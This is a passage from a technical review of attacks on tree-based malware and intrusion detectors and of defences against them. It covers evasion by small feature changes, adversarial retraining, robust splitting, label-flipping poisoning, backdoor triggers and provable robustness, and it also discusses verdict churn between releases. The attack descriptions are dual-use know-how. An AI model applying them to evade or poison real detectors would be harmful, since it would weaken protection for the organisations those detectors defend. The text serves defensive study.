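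Resisting small changes to known malware and detecting new kinds of malware are largely separate abilities. In the malware tree from the earlier sections, a malicious file with entropy 7.9 and no imports is far from both thresholds (entropy 7.2 and 12 imports), so small changes won't hide it. But a new kind of malware with entropy 6 lands in a benign leaf without any alteration. Robustness tests cover only small changes to known attacks.

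The share of port scans that the forest caught also depended heavily on the training sample. Across five runs with different samples and random seeds, it detected 81% to 85% of unseen scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three. This instability under retraining would not show up on known attacks, of which the forest caught practically 100%. The result matches Turney's point that different rules can agree on familiar records and disagree elsewhere.

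Robustness and AUC, two common measures, would have concealed XGBoost's weak detection of unseen attacks. XGBoost was as robust as the forest at budgets up to 0.2 but caught only about half as many unseen attacks. Its AUC on the unseen families averaged 0.966. For port scans alone, the AUC was 0.949, but the detection rate was 10%. Most scans scored higher than most benign flows but below the alert threshold, which only the highest-scoring 1% of benign flows exceeded.

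Learning from benign traffic alone did not help. An isolation forest, which flags records that random splits quickly separate from the rest, caught 10.5% of unseen attacks at the same alert rate. The gap between unseen and altered known attacks was smaller on a second corrected dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the forest caught 83.3% of unseen attacks and XGBoost 71.0%, compared with at least 99% of the altered ones.

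### Retraining on altered records

The simplest defence is to show the learner altered records with their correct labels. Rajhans and Khawarev used Square Attack at the full budget of 0.3 to alter some of the training records, added them to the original data in a ratio of one to four, and trained the models again. On the phishing pages, XGBoost's robustness index rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. (The starting value differs slightly from the 0.362 above because it comes from a separate run.)

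The other results were weaker. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but at the full budget the retrained forest was still right on only 7% of records. XGBoost's index rose by 0.075 on the same data. On the phishing pages, retraining lowered the forest's index from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev think the altered records were too extreme for a model that was already moderately robust, and recommend tuning the training budget. The retrained models were also tested against the same method that produced their training examples, which is the most favourable case for a defence.

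Kantchelian and colleagues had tried a more thorough version, adversarial boosting, on their images of the digits 2 and 6. Before adding each tree, they altered every training image to fool the trees built so far, changing at most 28 of its 784 pixels, and trained the next tree on both the original and altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images. The model's test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, although it needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4.

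The hardened model was the most robust of all those tested when robustness was measured by how many pixels had to change, but it was easier to evade than the original boosted model by the other three distance measures.

For example, suppose one detector relies on a single feature, and a malicious file is 0.4 from the threshold. Another detector takes a majority vote over five features, and the file is 0.1 from the threshold on each, so an attacker must cross three of the thresholds to flip the label.

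| Distance to a different label | One feature | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 1 | 3 |
| Largest change | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sum of changes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Euclidean length | 0.4 | 0.17 |

Training against large changes to a few features rewards a model for spreading its decision over many features, including some on which the classes barely differ. The model then resists an attacker who can change a few values completely but is vulnerable to one who can change all of them slightly. Kantchelian and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their model. Chen and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the failure. Each round's altered images affect only the trees added afterwards, so the first trees in the sum stay as fragile as they were.

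A security team has to decide which kind of change it expects before it hardens a classifier. Padding a file may change one or two features by a large amount, while repacking it may change dozens by a small amount.

### Robust splitting

Chen and colleagues changed how the learner scores its splits, so that every tree, including the first, is hardened. They illustrate this with ten points that have two features. An ordinary learner would split on one feature because that classifies eight of the ten correctly. But all ten points lie so close to the threshold that a small change can push any of them across, so in the worst case the split classifies none correctly. A split on the other feature classifies seven correctly, and no change of the same size can lower that number.

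Their learner gives each split the lowest score that any arrangement of the records within epsilon of its threshold could produce:

robust score(split) = the minimum of score(split) over all allowed changes

chosen split = the split with the largest robust score

With epsilon at zero, this is the ordinary learner.

Suppose a node holds 50 malicious and 50 benign files. Splitting on file entropy puts 45 malicious and 5 benign files on one side and the reverse on the other, which decreases Gini impurity by 0.32. Splitting on imports puts 40 malicious and 10 benign files on one side and the reverse on the other, a decrease of 0.18. Suppose also that 20 malicious and 20 benign files lie within epsilon of the entropy threshold, each on its correct side. If all 40 cross, each side holds 25 files of each class and the decrease is zero. If only two files of each class are that close to the import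 threshold, the decrease there falls to 0.135 at worst. An ordinary learner therefore splits on entropy, while the robust learner splits on imports because that split has the larger worst-case decrease.

Checking every arrangement takes too long, since 40 movable records can be arranged in about a trillion ways. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues score only four arrangements: no record moves, all the movable records go left, all go right, or each one switches sides. They keep the lowest of the four scores. This takes little extra time, but the worst arrangement may not be among the four.

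In their 2019 experiments, fooling the hardened models required larger changes on every dataset. With features scaled from 0 to 1, the average smallest change that fooled a single tree on breast cancer data rose from 0.173 to 0.463, with no loss of accuracy. On a web spam dataset, the average change found for a model of 100 boosted trees rose from 0.024 to 0.049, but accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.3%, which roughly doubled the errors. These distances come from an approximate search, because the exact search ran out of time, so the true minimums may be smaller. On the cod-rna data, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

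### Attackers with costs and one-way changes

Robust splitting assumes that every record can move in either direction by the same amount. But a malware author can't alter other people's harmless files, and can often move a feature in only one direction. In the example above, if only the malicious files could move, the entropy split would still reduce entropy by 0.095 in the worst case, rather than not at all.

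In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) describe the attacker by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule names a feature, the range of values to which it applies, how far the attacker may shift the value and what the shift costs. The attacker can combine rules in any order until the budget runs out. In their attacker model for census data, presenting one's job as "other service" costs 1, raising capital gains by up to $2,000 costs 50 and raising weekly working hours by up to four costs 100. They tested budgets of up to 120.

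Such rules can express the limits of a real attacker. If a team writes a rule for adding imports but none for removing them, malicious files can cross the import threshold in the malware tree from "at most 12" to "more than 12", which makes them look benign. A split that treats many imports of some suspicious kind as a sign of malware would be safe under the same rules, because adding imports could only make a file look more malicious.

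The TREANT learner also corrects a flaw in greedy hardening. A split that looks safe when made can become unsafe as the tree grows, because new leaves give the attacker new choices. The paper's example has seven records with true values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, with predictions scored by squared error. Only the record with value 0 is close enough to the root threshold for the attacker to move it across.

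| Tree | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|
| One ordinary split, predicting −1 and 2 | 5 |
| The same split, predicting −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Right side split again, predicting 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Right side split again, predicting 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

The ordinary split has an error of 2, but the error rises if the attacker moves the record with value 0 to the right, where the prediction is 2. TREANT accounts for this move and chooses predictions that limit the damage. If the learner then splits the right side as usual, it puts that record in a leaf that predicts 1, and the error appears to fall to 2.5. But the attacker can now cause a larger error by leaving the record on the left, where the prediction is −1.5. TREANT prevents this by enforcing a property called attack invariance, which requires the record's error on the right to stay at least as large as on the left. This raises the leaf's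 prediction from 1 to 1.5, and the worst-case error actually falls.

The TREANT paper compares a forof TREANT trees with adversarial boosting and with the robust splitting of Chen and colleagues. The table shows each method's AUC when the attacker had the largest budget and the method was trained for that budget.

| Data | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
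| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Robust splitting came last on all three datasets and was close to guessing on two. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to its four representative cases and its lack of attack invariance. The comparison favors TREANT, since the test attacker followed the kind of rules that TREANT trains against. The TREANT forest also kept most of its advantage when trained for a weaker attacker than it faced, which is useful to a team that can only guess the attacker's budget. None of the datasets comes from security, and the researchers chose how much of the budget each rule uses. A malware team would have to set these amounts itself, and a wrong amount would harden the model against the wrong change.

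Other methods can account for how hard each feature is to change in simpler ways. Chen and colleagues note that their learner could use a separate epsilon for each feature, and the exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues can give each feature its own weight when it counts how many change. Neither paper tests these options on security data. More recently, *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) proposed using randomness instead, answering each query with a few classifiers chosen at random from several trained on different features. This cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 32%, though only on 600 artificial records.

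### Switching to another near-optimal tree

The many near-optimal trees that make a learner unstable can also replace a tree that an attacker has learned to evade. In the example with 100 network flows, suppose an attacker makes feature A read "no" on every attack flow. The one-split tree on A then misses all 50 attacks. The tree on B, which was almost as accurate before the evasion, still catches the same 37 attacks.

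Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on small decision trees in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. For each dataset, they computed the Rashomon set, altered records in every way that fooled the best tree, and ran the other trees on the altered records. Trees that labeled the original data much as the best tree did were also fooled, while trees whose labels differed more got more of the altered records right.

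Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If two trees give the same label to an altered record, they are both right or both wrong, so

| accuracy of tree 1 − accuracy of tree 2 | ≤ share of altered records on which they disagree

If the best tree is right on 20% of the altered records and another tree agrees with it on 90% of them, the other tree can be right on at most 30%. Disagreement allows a better result but doesn't guarantee it, because the other tree may disagree on records that the best tree gets right.

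Hsu and colleagues suggest that an organisation could keep such a set and switch to a different tree when someone finds an evasion, which is faster than training a new one. Switching works against the particular records that fooled the old tree, but an attacker who can query the new tree can start again, and one who has seen several trees can look for a change that fools them all. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, switching still helped against an attacker who had seen several trees, partly because a single change that fools many different trees may not exist.

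Releasing many trees can reveal the data they were trained on. The researchers trained Rashomon sets on 100 records, gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the training data, and measured its errors. The program made fewer errors with more trees, and fewer still when the trees were very different from each other, which also makes them good replacements. This matters most for detectors that run on customers' machines, where an attacker can collect each new tree as the team releases it. If the training data include customers' private files, the team would have to limit how many different trees it releases.

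## Retraining and poisoned training data in security classifiers

Security teams often replace their detectors, and each replacement can change verdicts even on files that no attacker has altered. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. A detector that never learns from new samples becomes less effective. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) compared models trained on successive periods of a collection of Windows programs, and the oldest model's detection rate was often as much as 15 percentage points lower than the newest's.

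The new training labels are also less reliable than in most fields. Ghiani and colleagues used two collections of Android apps whose labels come from the antivirus scanners on the website VirusTotal. In one collection, an app counts as malware if at least ten scanners flag it, and in the other if at least four do. In both, an app counts as benign if no scanner flags it, so malware that no scanner recognises yet enters the training data as benign. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes a way to get labels with less human work, in which people label a few informative files and the detector labels those it is confident about, so its confident mistakes become training labels. Some of the training files also come from malware authors, who may be able to influence the labels too.

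Security teams can sometimes retrain less often. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found no significant trend in the detection rates of five frozen detectors over nine months. On malware from a different source, the frozen detectors still ranked files well, but their old cutoffs let about half of the malware through. The remedy was to refit the cutoff without retraining the models. If a team only lowers the cutoff, verdicts can change only from benign to malware, so the detector still catches every malicious file it caught before. Retraining the trees can change verdicts in both directions.

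### Verdicts that change between releases

Prediction churn is the share of records that an old and a new model label differently. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, and churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlap.

A negative flip is a record that the old model labelled correctly and the new one labels incorrectly. With only two labels, every changed verdict either corrects an error or creates one, so

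churn = corrected errors + negative flips

gain in accuracy = corrected errors − negative flips

The clearest measurement for trees is in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019), which describes work at the security company FireEye. Krisiloff trained a LightGBM model of 1,000 trees on Windows files from January to August 2017. He then added the files it had misclassified in September and October to the training data, retrained it with 1,100 trees, and tested both models on files from November and December. Accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new model misclassified 246 files that the old one had classified correctly, or 0.12% of the test files. By the formulas above, it also corrected the old model's errors on about 0.35% of the files, so roughly 0.47% of verdicts changed. Most of the training files stayed the same, so a team that replaces more of its data may see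 more churn.

Ghiani and colleagues updated neural network and linear detectors, not trees, every three months and measured negative flips separately for malware and benign apps. When a small neural network learned only from the newest apps, an update made it miss an average of about 3% of all malware that the previous version had caught. Retraining on all the data so far reduced this to 1.16% on one collection and 0.54% on the other. Some linear models newly missed more than 6%. The neural network's rate of new false alarms on benign apps was below 0.5%.

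Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 files a day, of which 20,000 are malicious, and a new release changes 0.5% of its verdicts. The table uses the rates for full retraining on the first collection, 1.16% for malware and 0.23% for benign apps.

| Changed verdicts per day | Files |
|---|---|
| Malware caught before and now missed | 232 |
| Benign files newly flagged | 2,254 |
| Old errors corrected | 2,514 |
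| Total | 5,000 |

The new release makes only 28 fewer errors than the old one, which raises accuracy by less than 0.003 percentage points, but 2,254 users or analysts a day would have to deal with new false alarms. A team that looked only at accuracy would see almost no change.

The 232 missed files can be worse than 232 files that no version ever caught. Ghiani and colleagues note that a few families dominate Android malware for years, and that malware writers keep reusing old code with small modifications. A signature identifies an exact known file, so it still catches the original but can fail on a modified copy, which the learned detector then has to recognise.

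Retraining can also break whatever a team has built around the detector. Krisiloff gives the example of a system that raises an alert if a web address scores above 0.9, or above 0.5 if the address is also on a blocklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, the team has to set both limits again. Rules that people read off a tree go out of date in the same way. In the earlier example of 100 network flows, an analyst who saw a tree that split on feature A might write a firewall rule to block flows with A = yes. Altering one training record makes B the root split, and the rule then disagrees with the new tree on 31 of the 100 flows.

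### Updating without reversing old verdicts

Boosted trees offer a simple way to limit negative flips. Krisiloff kept all 1,000 old trees and trained 100 new ones on top of them, instead of retraining the whole model. An old verdict then changes only if the new trees' scores outweigh the old total. This version made 113 new errors instead of 246, with 99.34% accuracy. The method works only if the features stay the same. It also keeps every old tree, including any that learned from bad labels.

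Krisiloff's other method retrained the model but gave less weight to the records that the old model had misclassified, so those records had less influence on the new model's splits. The new model made new errors on 0.09% of the test files and had the highest accuracy, 99.38%. Krisiloff suspects that many of the down-weighted records had wrong labels, in which case giving them less weight helped.

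Ghiani and colleagues instead penalise the new model for departing from the old one. They minimise

ordinary loss + λ × sum over records of (α + β × [1 if the old model was right, 0 if not]) × ½ × (new output − old output)²

With the researchers' settings of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty for departing from the old model is 1.5 times as large on records that the old model got right. For the network that learned only from the newest apps, the penalty cut newly missed malware from 3.17% to 1.05% on one collection and from 2.92% to 1.75% on the other. On the second collection, however, the total share of malware caught fell from 84.9% to 81.3%. Gradient boosting also minimises a loss, so it could use a similar penalty, but the researchers did not try this.

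A team can also keep the old model and combine its outputs with the new model's. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023), this reduced churn more than the existing methods tested, on image, text and tabular data. Retraining only when the data have shifted would give predictions fewer chances to flip. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining only after a detected shift required about 40% fewer models than retraining at every interval.

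### Labels changed on purpose

Poisoning means changing the training data to make the learned model worse. For example, if a spam filter learns from users' reports, an attacker might open an email account and mark spam as legitimate.

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* tests how much an attacker can damage random forests by changing only training labels. The attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, and can flip the labels of 1% to 10% of the training records, all from one class. The attack looks for the labels that hurt the model most when flipped. This takes a lot of computation because the model must be relearned many times, and the paper's main contribution is a way to relearn only the parts of each tree that a flip can affect.

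The researchers report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that really belong to the class (precision) with the share of the class that the model finds (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows this score for forests trained on clean data, on poisoned data, and on poisoned data with each of two defences.

| Dataset | Clean | Poisoned | Neighbour check | Small subsets |
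|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Accuracy fell less, from 94% to 81% on Spambase and from 96% to 88% on Musk2, where only 15% of the records belong to the smaller class. High accuracy could likewise hide the damage to a poisoned malware detector, because most files are benign.

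The first defence compares each training record with its nearest neighbours and relabels it if enough of them have a different label. The second is a variant of subbagging in which each model learns from only 2.5% to 20% of the data. On average, each defence recovered about 0.15 of the F1 score but left it about 0.16 below the clean score. The researchers chose the best settings for each defence, so a team that has to guess them may do worse. Only the breast cancer model recovered almost fully, probably because its classes are easy to separate (a single split already scores 0.95).

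These results are a reason for concern, but they don't measure the risk to a large malware detector. The largest dataset had 6,598 records, and the forests had at most 15 trees. In a dataset of three million files, 10% would be 300,000 labels, and few attackers could change that many or know the rest of the data. The attack also doesn't extend easily to boosted trees such as LightGBM, because each tree depends on the earlier ones, which a flipped label can change.

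Random label errors usually do less harm than chosen ones, but the size of the effect varies. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels lowered a forest's accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.75 percentage points. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) found a larger effect on a forest that sorted Windows malware into seven families. Its accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose from 10%. XGBoost and LightGBM did only slightly better, while another gradient boosting program held up well, though all of them had started at about 98% accuracy. A large ensemble therefore does not necessarily tolerate bad labels.

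### Proving that a few records can't change a verdict

Testing known attacks can't rule out a better one. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents a method for proving that no small set of injected training records could have changed the label a tree gives a particular record. The method assumes that an attacker may have added up to n records to the training data, so the clean data are the current data with up to n records removed. If the trees learned from all such datasets give the record the same label, the attacker could not have changed it.

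With 1,000 training records, up to ten of them injected, there are about 10²³ possible clean datasets, too many to learn a tree from each. But a learner chooses splits and labels from counts of records, and a computer can work out the lowest and highest value each count could have. Suppose a record lands in a leaf with nine training records, seven of them malware, and up to two of the nine may be the attacker's. Without the attacker's records, the share of malware is at least 5/7, or 71%, and the share of benign files is at most 2/7, or 29%, so the label is malware whichever records were injected.

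The splits can change too. Their tool, Antidote, keeps every split that could be the best one for some version of the data and follows the record through all of them, without building the rest of the tree. In the flow example, removing one flow can make B the root split instead of A. For a flow with "yes" for both features, the leaf still holds at least 39 attacks among 49 flows under A, or 36 among 44 under B, so the label stays the same even if the tree changes. For a flow with A = yes and B = no, the label can change, so it can't be proven safe.

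The researchers tested Antidote on images of the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images and trees of two levels. For 38 of 100 test images, they proved that 64 injected images, about 0.5% of the training data, could not have changed the label. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average. Checking the possible datasets one by one would have required training more than 10¹⁷⁴ trees.

For the other 62 images, the result is unknown. Antidote's ranges are sometimes wider than the real ones, so it can fail to prove that a safe label is safe. It can also run out of memory or time. On simplified black-and-white images with three-level trees, a version that keeps each possible split separate proved 52 of 100 labels safe. A version that merges the splits proved only 15, but took 0.7 seconds per image instead of 32. On the original greyscale images, also with three levels, the version that keeps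 splits separate reached its one-hour limit on every image, even with only 0.05% of the records in doubt.

The researchers tested trees of up to four levels, far smaller than a modern detector. The proof covers only injected records, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who changes the labels of existing ones, as in the Timber experiments. It also applies only to the exact record being classified. A malware author who can also alter the file can move it to a different leaf, for which there may be no proof.

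### Limiting the influence of any one record

Instead of checking a finished model, a team can use a learner that limits how much any record can matter. Differential privacy does this to protect the people in the data. A learner is differentially private if changing one training record multiplies the probability of any resulting tree by a factor of at most e^b. The number b is the privacy budget, and a smaller b means stronger privacy. (Papers usually write it as epsilon, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.)

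Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, built a learner called PrivaTree that meets this condition. It sorts each feature into ten bins, favours good splits but chooses among them partly at random, and adds similar randomness when it labels the leaves. The limit on one record also limits the effect of x poisoned records:

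expected accuracy after poisoning ≥ e^(−x × b) × expected accuracy on clean data

On a dataset of telescope signals, PrivaTree with b = 0.01 classified 58.5% of test records correctly without poisoning, compared with 78.1% for an ordinary tree. The formula guarantees PrivaTree at least 52.9% accuracy if 0.1% of the training records, about ten, are poisoned. If 0.5% are poisoned, the guarantee falls to 34.4%, which is worthless because the dataset has two classes of equal size and random guessing would be right half the time. Raising b to 0.1 improved PrivaTree's accuracy without poisoning to 65.4% but lowered the guarantee against ten poisoned records to 24.1%.

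Only three of the 16 datasets had a guarantee above 50% against 0.1% poisoning, and the telescope data had the highest. More data would help against an attacker who can add only a fixed number of records, but not much against one who can poison a fixed share. A larger dataset allows a smaller b for the same accuracy, but 0.1% of it is also more poisoned records, and the two effects roughly cancel.

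Private trees did much better in practice than the guarantee requires. Vos and colleagues tested a backdoor, a poisoning attack that makes the model give a chosen label to any input with a hidden mark. They added copies of the digit 0 with a small pattern in one corner and the label 1. With 0.01% of the training data poisoned, about one image out of 11,200, an ordinary tree labelled almost every marked 0 as a 1. Against PrivaTree, the attack worked less than 20% of the time on average, even with 1% of the data poisoned. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.6% to 95.1% with b = 0.1 and to 77.7% with b = 0.01, both probably too low for a malware team.

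Vos and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees from an existing method, Deep Partition Aggregation, which replaces the single readable tree with many trees that vote. It divides the training data into, say, 1,000 separate parts and trains one tree on each, so an added record can change only one tree's vote. If 700 trees label a file malware and 300 label it benign, an attacker needs to add at least 200 records to change the result. A team can calculate this guarantee for each file from its vote count. But each tree learns from only a thousandth of the data, so the method suits large datasets better than small ones.

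### Checks before a release

The best-supported check is to run the old and new detectors on a fixed set of labelled files and count the negative flips. Krisiloff measured flips this way, as did Ghiani and colleagues, and their results show that accuracy doesn't reveal them. Neither study tested whether the check improves a team's releases over time. The files should include recent ones that neither model has trained on, because a model tends to get its own training files right. The team should count flips on malware and benign files separately, since benign files would otherwise dominate the total, as they did in the example of 1,000,000 files.

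The set also has to be large. If the old detector caught 10,000 malicious files in the set and the new one misses none of them, the true rate of new misses could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence). With 20,000 malicious files a day, that would be up to six new misses.

Retraining a classifier on resampled data can show which verdicts are likely to change at the next update. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trained one extra model on a resampled version of the data and flagged the records on which the two models disagreed. On all eight chemistry datasets, this predicted flips better than a single model's uncertainty did. A security team could send the flagged files to a slower test. Nobody appears to have tested this on malware, but it requires only one more training run.

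Reviewing the training records that decide the top splits has the least evidence behind it. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* describes a way to find, for every node, the records whose labels could change the split if flipped. The paper uses this list to speed up an attack, but a defender could use it to decide which labels to check first. In the example of 100 flows, there are 16 whose removal would change the root split, and an analyst could check them in an afternoon. In a dataset of millions, probably no single record decides the root, so the team would have to review groups instead, for example by removing all the files from one supplier and relearning the tree.

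The closest evidence on reviewing labels comes from image networks. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a backdoor that an attacker plants by flipping 3% of the labels. They looked for images whose labels disagreed with those of similar images. This check had an AUC of 0.967 when they measured similarity with a separate network that had never seen the labels, but only 0.546, hardly better than guessing, when they used the poisoned network itself. A team that looks for bad labels by listing the files its current detector gets wrong has the same problem, because the detector learned from those labels.

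Dey and Islam also found that a better detection score doesn't guarantee a safer model. In one test, a rival method ranked the bad labels more accurately but left the backdoor 2.6 times as effective after retraining. Beyond a certain point, removing more bad labels didn't weaken the backdoor any further. They therefore judge a review by retraining the model on the remaining records and testing the result.
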